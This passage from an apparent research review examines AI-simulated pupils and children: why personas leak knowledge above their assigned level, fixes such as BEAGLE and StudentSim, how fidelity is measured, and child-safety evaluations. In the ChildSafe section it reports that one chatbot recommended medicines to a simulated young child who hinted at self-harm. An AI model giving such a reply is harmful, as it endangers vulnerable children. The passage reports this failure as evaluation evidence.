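| Knowledge | Simulated novices reason too smoothly; newer models scored further above real pupils | The model's knowledge causes these differences |
| Assistant training | Base models write more like real users than assistants do | A base model would keep to a child's level better |
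| Fading | Characters move towards default replies in long dialogues | A simulated child's knowledge rises as the persona fades |
| Convergence | Models take over their partners' roles, and clearer labels prevent it | Simulated pupils pick up knowledge from teachers in this way |

Assistant training, combined with the knowledge it encourages the model to use, seems to best explain leaks in a first reply. Fading and convergence require a conversation, so they can only explain the increase. Another possible explanation for the increase is that the model continued earlier leaks in the conversations replayed to Raphael.

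### Experiments that would separate them

One useful test would give a persona a level above the model's default. This is hard to do with arithmetic, where the default is already the right answer, but Kegan's stages leave room on both sides. Gemini 3.1 Pro's default answers received a rating of stage 4, so it could play adults at stages 3 and 5 in long conversations with partners at either stage. Fading and convergence then predict different results:

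| Persona | Partner | If personas fade | If speakers converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 | Stage 3 | Rises towards 4 | Stays at 3 |
| Stage 3 | Stage 5 | Rises towards 4 | Rises towards 5 |
| Stage 5 | Stage 3 | Falls towards 4 | Falls towards 3 |
| Stage 5 | Stage 5 | Falls towards 4 | Stays at 5 |

The first and last rows are the most informative, because only one of the two explanations predicts a change. If assistant training were the whole cause, both personas should already be too close to stage 4 in their first replies and move little afterwards. People who don't know the assigned stages would have to rate the answers. The result might not carry over to knowledge of arithmetic.

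To test whether assistant training causes the drift, researchers could have a base model and its assistant version play Raphael from the same written script. They would first need to check that the base model can subtract correctly without a persona, since otherwise its mistakes might not come from playing him. If both versions then showed skills above Raphael's level equally often, assistant training would be an unlikely cause. A second test could give one model Raphael's profile and ask it either to answer as him or to predict what he would write. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, so any difference would have to come from the request.

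The effect of length is easy to confuse with the effect of the teacher's latest question. To separate them, researchers could ask Raphael the same subtraction problem at the start, after 10 turns about pets and football, and after 30. If fading is the cause, he should answer correctly more often after the longer conversations. If the question itself is the trigger, the rate should stay about the same. Convergence also predicts no increase, because nobody has mentioned regrouping. In an open-weight model, researchers could also check whether Raphael moves towards the assistant on the Assistant Axis just before a leak. They could then steer him away from the assistant to test whether that movement causes the leak.

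## What makes an assigned level hold?

Researchers haven't settled why simulated learners exceed their level, but developers have already tried several fixes. They have written more precise descriptions of the learner, kept a record of the learner in separate software, trained the model on real students' answers, and checked each reply during the conversation.

### Describing the learner

Yuan and colleagues' "epistemic state specification" describes what a learner knows, why it makes errors and whether it can learn. The table shows the specification's five levels, with invented examples.

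| Level | What the developer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | Nothing about knowledge | "You are seven" |
| E1, static bounded | A fixed list of what the learner knows and doesn't know | Can't regroup |
| E2, curriculum-indexed | Knowledge that changes with an outside signal | Can regroup from unit 4 onwards |
| E3, misconception-structured | Explicit wrong rules that produce the errors | Takes the smaller digit from the larger |
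| E4, calibrated or learned | Knowledge and learning fitted to data from real students | Gives up the wrong rule as often as real pupils do |

A reporting card lists what a developer must show to claim each level. For E3, the same misconception has to produce similar errors on problems with the same structure. The card also requires everything from the lower levels, so a pupil like Raphael would count only as E1. He has the explicit wrong rule that E3 requires, but he never learns, so he lacks the changing state that E2 requires. Yuan and colleagues don't apply the card this strictly. They place a system called Generative Students at E3, although they describe no way for its students' confusions to change. The completed card is therefore more informative than the level alone.

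Here is an invented specification for a pupil who has Raphael's misconception but can learn:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Can use | Subtraction facts up to 20, the names of the place values, working column by column |
| Can't use | Regrouping, or adding back to check an answer |
| Wrong rule | Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column |
| What changes the rule | The teacher shows how to trade a ten for ten ones, and the pupil then works through one problem with help |
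| What doesn't change it | "Try again", the right answer alone, or help with another skill |
| After the change | Regroups, but goes back to the old rule if the next column to the left has a 0 on top |

This is precise enough to predict answers:

| Problem | Right answer | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 182 − 125 | 57 | 63 | 57 |
| 304 − 126 | 178 | 222 | 182 |

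The last problem is the most useful one to ask after the lesson because a pupil who has half learned regrouping answers 182, while a model that has dropped the role answers 178.

But a detailed specification doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. Raphael's profile is about as detailed as this one, and he still leaks. The skill cards for the intelligence test were also detailed, and GPT-5.4 still remembered every digit. Yuan and colleagues have not tested whether their specifications prevent leakage. Their card does include where the developer enforces each limit. If a limit is enforced only in the prompt, it holds only if the model follows the prompt. For subtraction, a short program could calculate the answer, 63 or 182, and the model would only have to word it.

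### Keeping the record outside the model

Two of the systems that Yuan and colleagues review restrict the model in this way. MATHVC, a virtual maths classroom, gives each simulated pupil a version of the problem with errors built in. If a reply includes a quantity missing from that pupil's version, the software blocks it or has the model write another. In HypoCompass, beginners help a simulated student debug a program. The model is allowed to complete code but not to suggest the cause of the bug, so the beginner has to work that out.

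BEAGLE, which Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *BEAGLE*, introduced in February 2026, controls much more of the simulated student's behaviour. Its students write short Python programs, mostly about physics. Each run has up to 30 steps, and a typical step works like this:

1. A statistical model chooses what the student is doing. It picks a phase (planning, trying things out, monitoring or reflecting), how long the phase lasts, and whether the student is writing code, debugging or checking results. The probabilities come from logs of nine sessions with real students.
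2. A knowledge tracker supplies the probability that the student has mastered each skill, such as writing a loop. It can also block a concept completely. The prompt then says that the student has never heard of it, and only a tutor's hint can remove the block.
3. A language model, the "Strategist", turns this information into a goal, a state of mind and an instruction.
4. In a separate call, the "Executor" writes the code and the student's spoken thoughts. It has to follow the instruction even if the plan is bad.
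5. The software runs the code when the activity calls for it. If the student is in the trying-out phase, the software removes the details of any error message before the model sees it.
6. If the student is monitoring or reflecting, the tracker updates its probabilities.

The update uses a standard method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a student who has a skill applies it correctly 95% of the time and that one who lacks it succeeds by luck 20% of the time. If *m* is the probability of mastery, a correct answer changes it to

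*m*′ = 0.95*m* / (0.95*m* + 0.20(1 − *m*))

The tracker then adds a 25% chance that a student who still lacked the skill has just learned it:

*m*″ = *m*′ + 0.25(1 − *m*′)

If a skill starts at 0.10, *m*′ is 0.35 and *m*″ is 0.51. The tracker classifies a skill as unknown below 0.3 and mastered at 0.7 or above, so one correct answer moves this skill from unknown to partly known. A hint about a blocked concept counts as one correct answer.

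### Does repeating errors make a simulated student realistic?

Wang and colleagues compared BEAGLE, which runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a plain prompt to the same model and with SimStudent, an older simulator that follows explicit rules it learned through interaction. Each system made 50 attempts at programming the flight of a particle.

| | Solved the task | Average steps | Error recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
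| Plain model | 100% | 6 | 7.8% |
| BEAGLE | 10% | 29 | 86.2% |
| SimStudent | 0% | 30 | 92.0% |

Error recurrence is the share of error types in a run that occur at least twice. If a student triggers Python's TypeError three times and its NameError once, error recurrence for that run is 50%. Wang and colleagues argue that real beginners keep repeating errors because they can't diagnose them, while a language model fixes them at once.

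The BEAGLE paper doesn't report a recurrence rate for real students. It places BEAGLE's rate of 86.2% within a "realistic novice envelope", but the two ends of that range are the plain model and SimStudent, which are both simulators. If real beginners repeat half of their error types, BEAGLE is too persistent. The researchers had recordings of 13 Python sessions with real students, which might have supplied this rate.

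The recurrence measure also reflects things other than gaps in knowledge. Two unrelated mistakes can both cause a TypeError, and a student who finishes in six steps has few chances to repeat anything. Hiding the error message probably makes repetition more likely. When Wang and colleagues removed the knowledge tracker, recurrence rose slightly, to 90.2%, so the high rate doesn't show that the tracker keeps the student at a level.

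The evidence for separating the Strategist from the Executor is better. When one model did both jobs, recurrence fell to 65.3%, which suggests that it was correcting the mistakes it had planned. The evidence for blocked concepts consists mainly of examples. When Python's maths library was blocked, one simulated student replaced the sine of an angle with the angle divided by 90, a wrong but inventive workaround.

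Wang and colleagues did compare other aspects of BEAGLE with real students. Its balance of writing and debugging was closer to the students' than that of any other system tested. They also showed 71 people animated replays of code by real students and by BEAGLE. The viewers identified the source correctly 52.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. But they saw only the code, after software had split BEAGLE's large edits into small steps that looked like typing. The viewers never talked to the simulated student, and its tutor was also a language model.

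Newer models are harder to hold back, even with the same controls:

| Model inside BEAGLE | Solved the task | Error recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 65.8% |

With Gemini 3 Flash, simulated students meant to be weak solved the task as often as those meant to be strong. The controls limit what the model sees and when it acts, but the model still writes the code. Similarly, Ambati and colleagues' simulated pupil often used skills in its replies that its separate record listed as missing.

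### Training on one student's answers

Developers can train a smaller model to answer like a particular student instead of restricting a capable one. *StudentSim*, published in September 2026, does this for chess, English as a second language and maths. A small model trained on real data has also produced child dialogues with more realistic fragments, and simulated pupils trained on written examples have corrected mistakes more selectively.

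One student's records are rarely enough to train a model, so the researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on pooled records from 100 chess players, 200 English learners or 200 maths students, which taught it common mistakes in the subject. They then continued training a separate copy for each of 60 students, using about 1,000 records per chess player, 73 per English learner and 153 per maths student. The tests used each student's later work, which the model had not seen.

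Fidelity measures how well the simulator matches the real student. In chess it is the share of positions where both choose the same move, and in maths the share of questions where both choose the same option out of four. In English it compares the rate and types of errors in their essays. Responsiveness measures how often the simulator gives the correct answer after making a mistake and receiving guidance from a tutor.

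| | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, *StudentSim* | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, *StudentSim* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

The large gain in chess fidelity is partly due to unequal information. The trained simulators' prompts listed five likely moves from Maia2, the system trained on human games, while GPT-5.4's prompts did not. Maia2 alone scores 0.454, so the fairer estimate of what the training added is about 0.06. In maths, the gain over GPT-5.4 is about 26 more matching answers out of 990. Those matches include questions the student got right, so they don't measure how well the simulator reproduces the student's mistakes.

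The responsiveness score gives credit only for the corrected answer in English, maths and chess, so Raphael, who is supposed to resist guidance, would score 0. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance, so the real students never saw it.

People took part only in a later test, in which eight competitive chess players rated AI tutors. They rated a tutor trained with the pooled chess simulator higher than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the first tutor's training also penalised explanations that misdescribed the board, and the second's did not, so the better simulated student may not be the only reason for the higher ratings.

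### Checking replies during the conversation

Some methods change what happens at each turn without changing the model or the persona's description. Luo and Laban's fix for echoing, where a model slips into its partner's role, changes only the speaker labels. The software labels a pupil's "I got 63" as "self" for the model playing the pupil and "partner" for the model playing the teacher.

Human raters found no echoing with these labels, but an automatic judge flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations, depending on the pair of models. The paper's text says that people read every conversation with the new labels, while a note to the results says that they checked the ones the judge had flagged. If the note is right, they could have missed echoing in the other conversations.

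Labeling the speakers more clearly probably wouldn't stop Raphael's leaks. When Xu and colleagues replayed his conversations, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile about equally often whether or not it received the pupil's lines as its own. The leaks come from what he knows, as he seems to remember that he is the pupil.

A more direct approach is to inspect each reply and rewrite the bad ones. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, do this for adult characters, such as an anxious, introverted journalist. Their aim, which they call "Dynamic Persona Coherence", is to keep the personality fixed while the character's mood, stress and sense of purpose change with events. GPT-4o estimates the effect of each event, and the software updates each score to match. A promotion might raise mood by 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale and also increase stress.

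A critic, again GPT-4o, then scores the reply:

score = min(identity, ½(mood + stress and purpose))

The score is the lower of the two values, so a fitting mood can't make up for a lapse in personality. If the score is below 0.6, a corrector rewrites the reply, using up to three good replies from similar situations as examples, and the critic scores it again.

Qi and colleagues tested five characters in scripted events over roughly 100 to 150 turns, with three different models. The average score rose from 0.73 with a plain character description to 0.92 with the full system. Only 15% of that gain came from the corrector, and the rest came from keeping track of mood, stress and purpose. This comparison favours the full system, because the plain description gave a neutral mood throughout. Identity already scored 0.95 without any of these additions, so we learn little from the experiment about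 how to rescue a persona whose main traits are slipping.

The identity score could also encourage caricature. Each trait earns 1 point if the reply shows it, 0.25 if it doesn't come up and 0 if the reply contradicts it. The identity score is 0.4 times the lowest value plus 0.6 times the average. If a reply shows one of three traits and the other two don't come up, it scores

0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40

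and the corrector rewrites it. The full system's average identity score was 1.00, which by these rules means that practically every reply displayed every trait. A similar critic might make Raphael announce "I like to solve it my way" even more often than he does now.

A critic for a simulated pupil would also need to recognise leaks reliably. Suppose 15 of 100 replies leak, and the critic judges 80% of both good and bad replies correctly. It catches 12 leaks and misses three, but it also rejects 17 of the 85 good replies. The 80% is an illustration, though close to the 81% agreement between Xu and colleagues' model judges and their manual review. In arithmetic, a program could compare the pupil's answer with the answer the wrong rule produces, but it couldn't judge an explanation so easily.

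The methods hold different things steady, and only the written profiles have direct evidence about how well a level lasts in conversation with people.

| Method | What it holds steady | Main cost | Tested in conversation with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Nothing by itself, but it defines what counts as a leak | An expert has to write each profile | Yes, teachers talked to Raphael, who still leaked |
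| BEAGLE's outside controls | The pattern of work and the repetition of errors | Student logs, a list of skills, software to grade each skill, several model calls per step | No, people watched replays of code |
| *StudentSim*'s training | One student's typical answers to separate questions | 73 to 1,000 training records per student and a separate model for each | No, people rated a tutor trained with it |
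| Luo and Laban's labels | Which speaker the model is playing | Almost nothing | No, people only read the conversations |
| Qi and colleagues' critic and corrector | Personality, and a mood that fits past events | Extra model calls for every reply | No, the characters responded to scripted events |

### Holding a level while the learner learns

A teacher practising with Raphael needs his misconception to last, but a developer testing a tutor needs a pupil who improves when the teaching is good. Both can use the same kind of specification if it sets the conditions for change instead of a permanent level. Under such a specification, Raphael keeps his rule whatever the teacher does, while the pupil in the subtraction example changes the rule after a demonstration and one problem with help.

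Qi and colleagues separate personality from mood, and a similar separation could work for pupils. Age and manner of speaking would stay fixed during a lesson, while knowledge of regrouping could change. Any critic would then need to be given the pupil's current state, since the pupil should answer 57 to 182 − 125 only after the lesson.

The harder problem is deciding how easily the simulated pupil should learn. In BEAGLE, a hint about a blocked concept always removes the block. In *StudentSim*, every training example with guidance ends in the corrected answer. But in the trial by Google and Eedi, about a third of real pupils were still wrong after a written hint about their mistake. Yuan and colleagues warn that a simulated pupil who masters a difficult idea after a simple hint could be a "pedagogical placebo", because teachers would feel they were practising well while learning to rely on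 shallow hints.

It is also unclear whether better teaching helps BEAGLE's students more. Wang and colleagues gave weak simulated students help from one of four kinds of tutor at five fixed points. The students solved the task in two to five runs out of ten, depending on the tutor, and in three out of ten without hints. These differences are too small to interpret.

Neither system bases its simulated learning on how real students learn. BEAGLE takes the timing of its students' work from real logs, but its 25% chance of learning a skill is a standard value from earlier research. *StudentSim* copies students' first answers from real records and assumes that guidance should lead to the right answer. To reach E4, a developer would need records of how real students answered after different kinds of help, including cases where the help didn't work.

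## How should a simulated stage be tested, and what can it be used for?

How good a simulated pupil has to be depends on its use, but any test should catch the failures researchers have already found. Measuring only accuracy would miss most of them. In this invented example, a real pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and two simulators try to answer as that pupil would.

| Problem | Right answer | Real pupil | Simulator A | Simulator B |
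|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 79 − 34 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 56 − 12 | 44 | 44 | 46 | 34 |
| 182 − 125 | 57 | 63 | 63 | 57 |
| 94 − 38 | 56 | 64 | 64 | 56 |
| 71 − 46 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 52 |

The pupil and both simulators get three problems right. But A gives the pupil's own answer four times and B only once. Accuracy hides this because opposite faults cancel out:

simulator's right answers − pupil's right answers = problems only the simulator got right − problems only the pupil got right

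This is 1 − 1 for A and 2 − 2 for B, both 0, so a test should count too much competence and too little competence separately. It should also compare the wrong answers with those the pupil's rule gives. B gets 71 − 46 wrong, as it should, but its answer, 52, doesn't come from that rule.

Counting how often the simulator and the pupil are both right or both wrong is an improvement, but it can also mislead. *HACHIMI-II* matched real third-graders' results on 75% of maths questions, versus 53% for a model told to role-play a student. But the pupils were right 83% of the time, so a program that answered every question correctly would have matched their results 83% of the time. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which uses records from 5,000 students, reports that four models barely reached a trivial baseline when predicting students' results.

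### What real pupils add to a test

Suppose three pupils score 40%, 60% and 80%, and a simulator scores 60% when playing each of them. The simulator matches their average but misses the differences between them. *HACHIMI-II* measures the mismatch by sorting both sets of scores and averaging the gaps between them, here (20 + 0 + 20) / 3, or about 13 points.

Role-play does badly on this measure. In the same study, simple role-play prompts gave nearly every learner the same accuracy. This was too low on the third-grade maths questions, at about 50% when real pupils averaged 83%, and too high on science questions from a Brazilian secondary-school exam, at about 82% when real students averaged 39%. *HACHIMI-II*'s own predictions, which use each learner's earlier answers, reduced the average gap from about 33 points to 4 in maths and from 41 to 17 in science. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated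 Response* (2026) describes a similar problem with 379 algebra questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Models that decide the answers themselves have trouble making weak and strong students perform differently.

Real groups also differ from each other, so a fair test has to allow for this. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* splits its 2,359 Norwegian pupils into two halves, keeping each class together. One half averaged 69% and the other 66%, and the distance between their score distributions was only 0.006, compared with at least 0.63 for the prompted models. A simulator that got close to 0.006 would be about as good as a second group of real pupils on this measure, so there would be little point in requiring a smaller distance.

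A match on one task may also be a coincidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's visual reasoning looked right for a seven-year-old only because it was equally weak at every age it simulated, so a test should cover several abilities and more than one age. The tasks should be new too, because a model can answer a famous one like the chocolate story from memory.

### Scoring each turn

An average over a whole conversation can hide at what point a persona fails. Suppose one simulated pupil keeps to its profile for ten replies and departs from it in the next ten, while another departs from it in every second reply. Both keep to their profiles in half their replies, but a teacher could still use the first pupil for short exercises.

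Turn-by-turn scores can also mislead when the model receives the real student's earlier replies at each turn. This was the setup in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, where every method matched real students poorly in the early turns. The models had more information in later turns, and their own lapses could not build up, so the poor early scores do not show that simulated students become more realistic as a conversation goes on.

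To measure drift, testers have to let the model write its own side of the conversation. They then have no real reply to compare with each line, so they should ask, at fixed points, set questions that real pupils of the same level have also answered.

### Who judges the replies?

A program can check whether an answer such as 63 follows from a pupil's rule, but assessing explanations, tone and developmental stage requires judgment. Language models cost less than human judges, but they may share the simulator's tendencies. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models' judgments of which questions were hard were closer to each other than to people's. A model judge might accept a simulated pupil's mistake as typical only because it would have predicted the same mistake.

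Human judges also disagree, especially about finer distinctions. In *HACHIMI-II*, three annotators agreed well on whether a student's reply was correct (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but less well on what had caused an error (0.66). GPT-5.4's agreement with their majority view fell similarly, from 0.83 to 0.60. Readers had similar trouble with Kegan's in-between stages. A claim that a simulator makes the right kind of error therefore depends on less reliable judgments than a claim that it makes the right number of errors.

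Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a judge that agrees with people, as *HACHIMI-II* did after comparing five models. They can also mix in replies from real people whose level they know, without telling the judge which are which. If a judge rates real seven-year-olds at the level of nine-year-olds, a high rating for a simulated seven-year-old isn't good evidence of leakage.

The judge should also not be used to train the simulator. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* warns that a model trained on another model's ratings may learn to exploit errors in those ratings.

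### Safety tests with simulated children

*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* introduces ChildSafe, which tests how chatbots respond to simulated children in four age groups, from 6–8 to 15–17. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from 2025, in short conversations about subjects such as schoolwork, friendship and things their parents had forbidden. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 1 on nine aspects of safety, including privacy and resistance to manipulation. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 0.78, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the worst, 0.70.

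Across the four chatbots, the average was 0.715 with the youngest children and 0.797 with those aged 9–11. The paper calls this an 11.5% drop, but that is the difference as a share of the lower score. The drop from the higher score is 10.3%.

The overall score weights each aspect of safety differently at each age, but this explains little of the gap. If the chatbots had earned their average score on each aspect with both groups, their overall scores would have been 0.756 and 0.763.

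ChildSafe's results don't fit well with its explanation that safety training suits adult users better than children. The study included no simulated adults, and the average was highest with 9- to 11-year-olds, not with the teenagers, who should sound most like adults. The researchers also made the youngest personas' wording more random and their messages shorter, so the chatbots may have had trouble interpreting those messages for reasons that have little to do with age.

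Some uses, such as testing a chatbot's safety, don't require realistic child personas. In one conversation, a simulated 6- to 8-year-old has a bad stomach ache, doesn't want to tell their mother and asks what medicine will make it stop forever. DeepSeek-V3.1 suggested common medicines and advised following the dosage instructions. That reply is dangerous whether or not the child's other messages are realistic. The researchers therefore treat a failure as evidence that a chatbot is unsafe, without taking a pass as a guarantee of safety.

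Comparing ages or estimating how often children would receive bad advice requires much more realistic personas. Even a persona's style matters, because chatbots respond to signs that they are talking to a child. Arif and colleagues found that hints of a child speaker raised safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and that stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. A chatbot could therefore look less safe than it would be with real children if the simulated child sounds too adult, or safer if the child sounds too childish.

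The sample conversations in the ChildSafe paper also suggest some confusion about roles. In all four, the opening message sounds like a child's, and the simulated child replies to it. One opening message asks for help with fractions, and the simulated teenager answers, "im happy to assist". Anyone using such a test should check that the simulated children are asking for help rather than offering it.

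### Predicting how hard exam questions are

Exam developers normally try out new questions on real students, which is slow and expensive. They then estimate each question's difficulty with item response theory. Its simplest version gives every student an ability θ and every question a difficulty *b*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

A student with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 1. In a group of 100 such students, about 50 would miss the easier question and 73 would miss the harder one.

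If the simulated students instead know too much and have an ability of 4, they have a 98% chance of answering the easier question correctly and a 95% chance on the harder one. About two in 100 would miss the easier question and five would miss the harder one. Random variation could easily hide a difference that small. Fukuhara and Domingue (2026) use the term "over-knowledge" in their work on simulated students and exam statistics, and Xu and colleagues see their own findings on competence leakage as consistent with that concern.

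Generating thousands more answers would fix this only if the few errors fell on the questions that real examinees find hard. A less capable model makes more errors, but *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cautions that those errors may not follow the order of difficulty for real examinees. The most useful simulated examinee may therefore know enough to answer the easy questions, but not enough to answer every question.

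Training on real answers is a more direct way to get the right errors. Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, used two collections of written answers. One had about 85,000 answers to 49 reading questions for sixth-graders, and the other had 10,834 solutions to 50 programming problems. Their method works as follows:

1. They estimate each real student's ability from the scores.
2. They train a model to write a student's answer when given the question and that student's ability as a number.
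3. They show the model pairs of real answers to the same question and train it to prefer the one whose score is more likely at the stated ability.
4. The model answers new questions as a population of students with realistic abilities. Another model scores the answers, and item response theory turns the scores into difficulties.

The method includes a third step because the model's answers did not always fit the stated ability after the second. With this step, the method predicted difficulty better than the alternatives tested. But it needs thousands of real answers to similar questions, so it is easier to use for extending an existing exam than for helping to create a new kind. The scoring is also imperfect, since the scoring model's agreement with human markers on the reading questions was 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

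Simulated students can't yet replace a trial with real ones. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with real test takers in three subjects and found none reliable enough to stand in for them. The medical study suggests the more modest use of flagging questions that seem unusually easy or hard, so that experts can review them before the exam. A wrong prediction then wastes some of the experts' time, but it could lead to unfair marks if it were used to set the exam.

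### What a trainee teacher could learn wrongly

A trainee who practises with a simulated pupil learns from how the pupil reacts. If the pupil improves too easily, those reactions contain little information. As *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* reports, simulated pupils may not hold on to a misconception when a teacher responds to it. Suppose a pupil corrects its answer 90% of the time after feedback on the right misconception and 88% of the time after feedback on the wrong one, and a trainee identifies the right misconception half the time. When the pupil gives the correct answer, the chance that the trainee's diagnosis was right is

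0.90 / (0.90 + 0.88) ≈ 0.51

So the trainee has learned almost nothing about whether the diagnosis was right. If the pupil instead improved 65% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 33% after an incorrect one, the chance that the diagnosis was right would be 0.65 / 0.98, or about 66%. All four rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that a trainee can't be certain of a diagnosis even with a fairly realistic pupil.

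The trainee could also pick up bad habits. If a short hint always works, the trainee has no reason to ask how the pupil got 63 or to set another problem to check that the pupil has understood. The trainee might stop after the first correct answer, even though a real pupil may only have guessed or copied the method.

A pupil who never improves, like Raphael, carries the opposite risk. A trainee who meets only such pupils might conclude that explaining is useless.

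Nobody appears to have tested whether practice with leaky simulated pupils makes people teach worse. The nearest evidence is that the chess players preferred the AI tutor trained with *StudentSim*, but they may have preferred it for other reasons. Researchers could randomly assign trainees to practice with a leaky pupil or a more faithful one, then compare how well they diagnose real pupils' mistakes.

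A practice system could show trainees the pupil's profile after the session and mark the replies that didn't fit it. A trainee would then know that "295 apples" was a fault in the simulation, not a result of good teaching. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* recommends trying any educational AI tool with real students before wide use.

### When a low score belongs to the persona

A prompt that makes a simulated pupil less able can also make the model look less able than it is. In *HACHIMI-II*, the model Qwen3.5-397B role-played pupils and got about half of the third-grade maths questions right, but about 82% of the secondary-school science questions. A model that knows secondary-school science is unlikely to struggle with third-grade maths. It more likely played a weak pupil in maths and largely ignored the role in science, though errors in matching its answers to the answer key could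 also have lowered the maths score. One way to check is to ask the same questions without a persona.

High scores are easier to interpret. If a persona repeats a long string of digits correctly, the model can do so too. The model's ability is therefore at least as high as the persona's score, as long as the model didn't guess the answers or remember them from training.

A persona can affect test performance even when its description doesn't mention ability. In Kim, Hong and Kim's experiment, prompts for different moral stages also affected performance on academic questions. Marks and colleagues describe the default assistant as one of the characters a model can play. If so, even an ordinary capability test measures the performance of a particular persona.

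Reports of capability tests should give the exact wording of any persona and the model's score without one, or say that no persona was used. To find out the most a model can do, testers should try several personas and then retest the best one on new questions, because the highest of several scores is partly luck.
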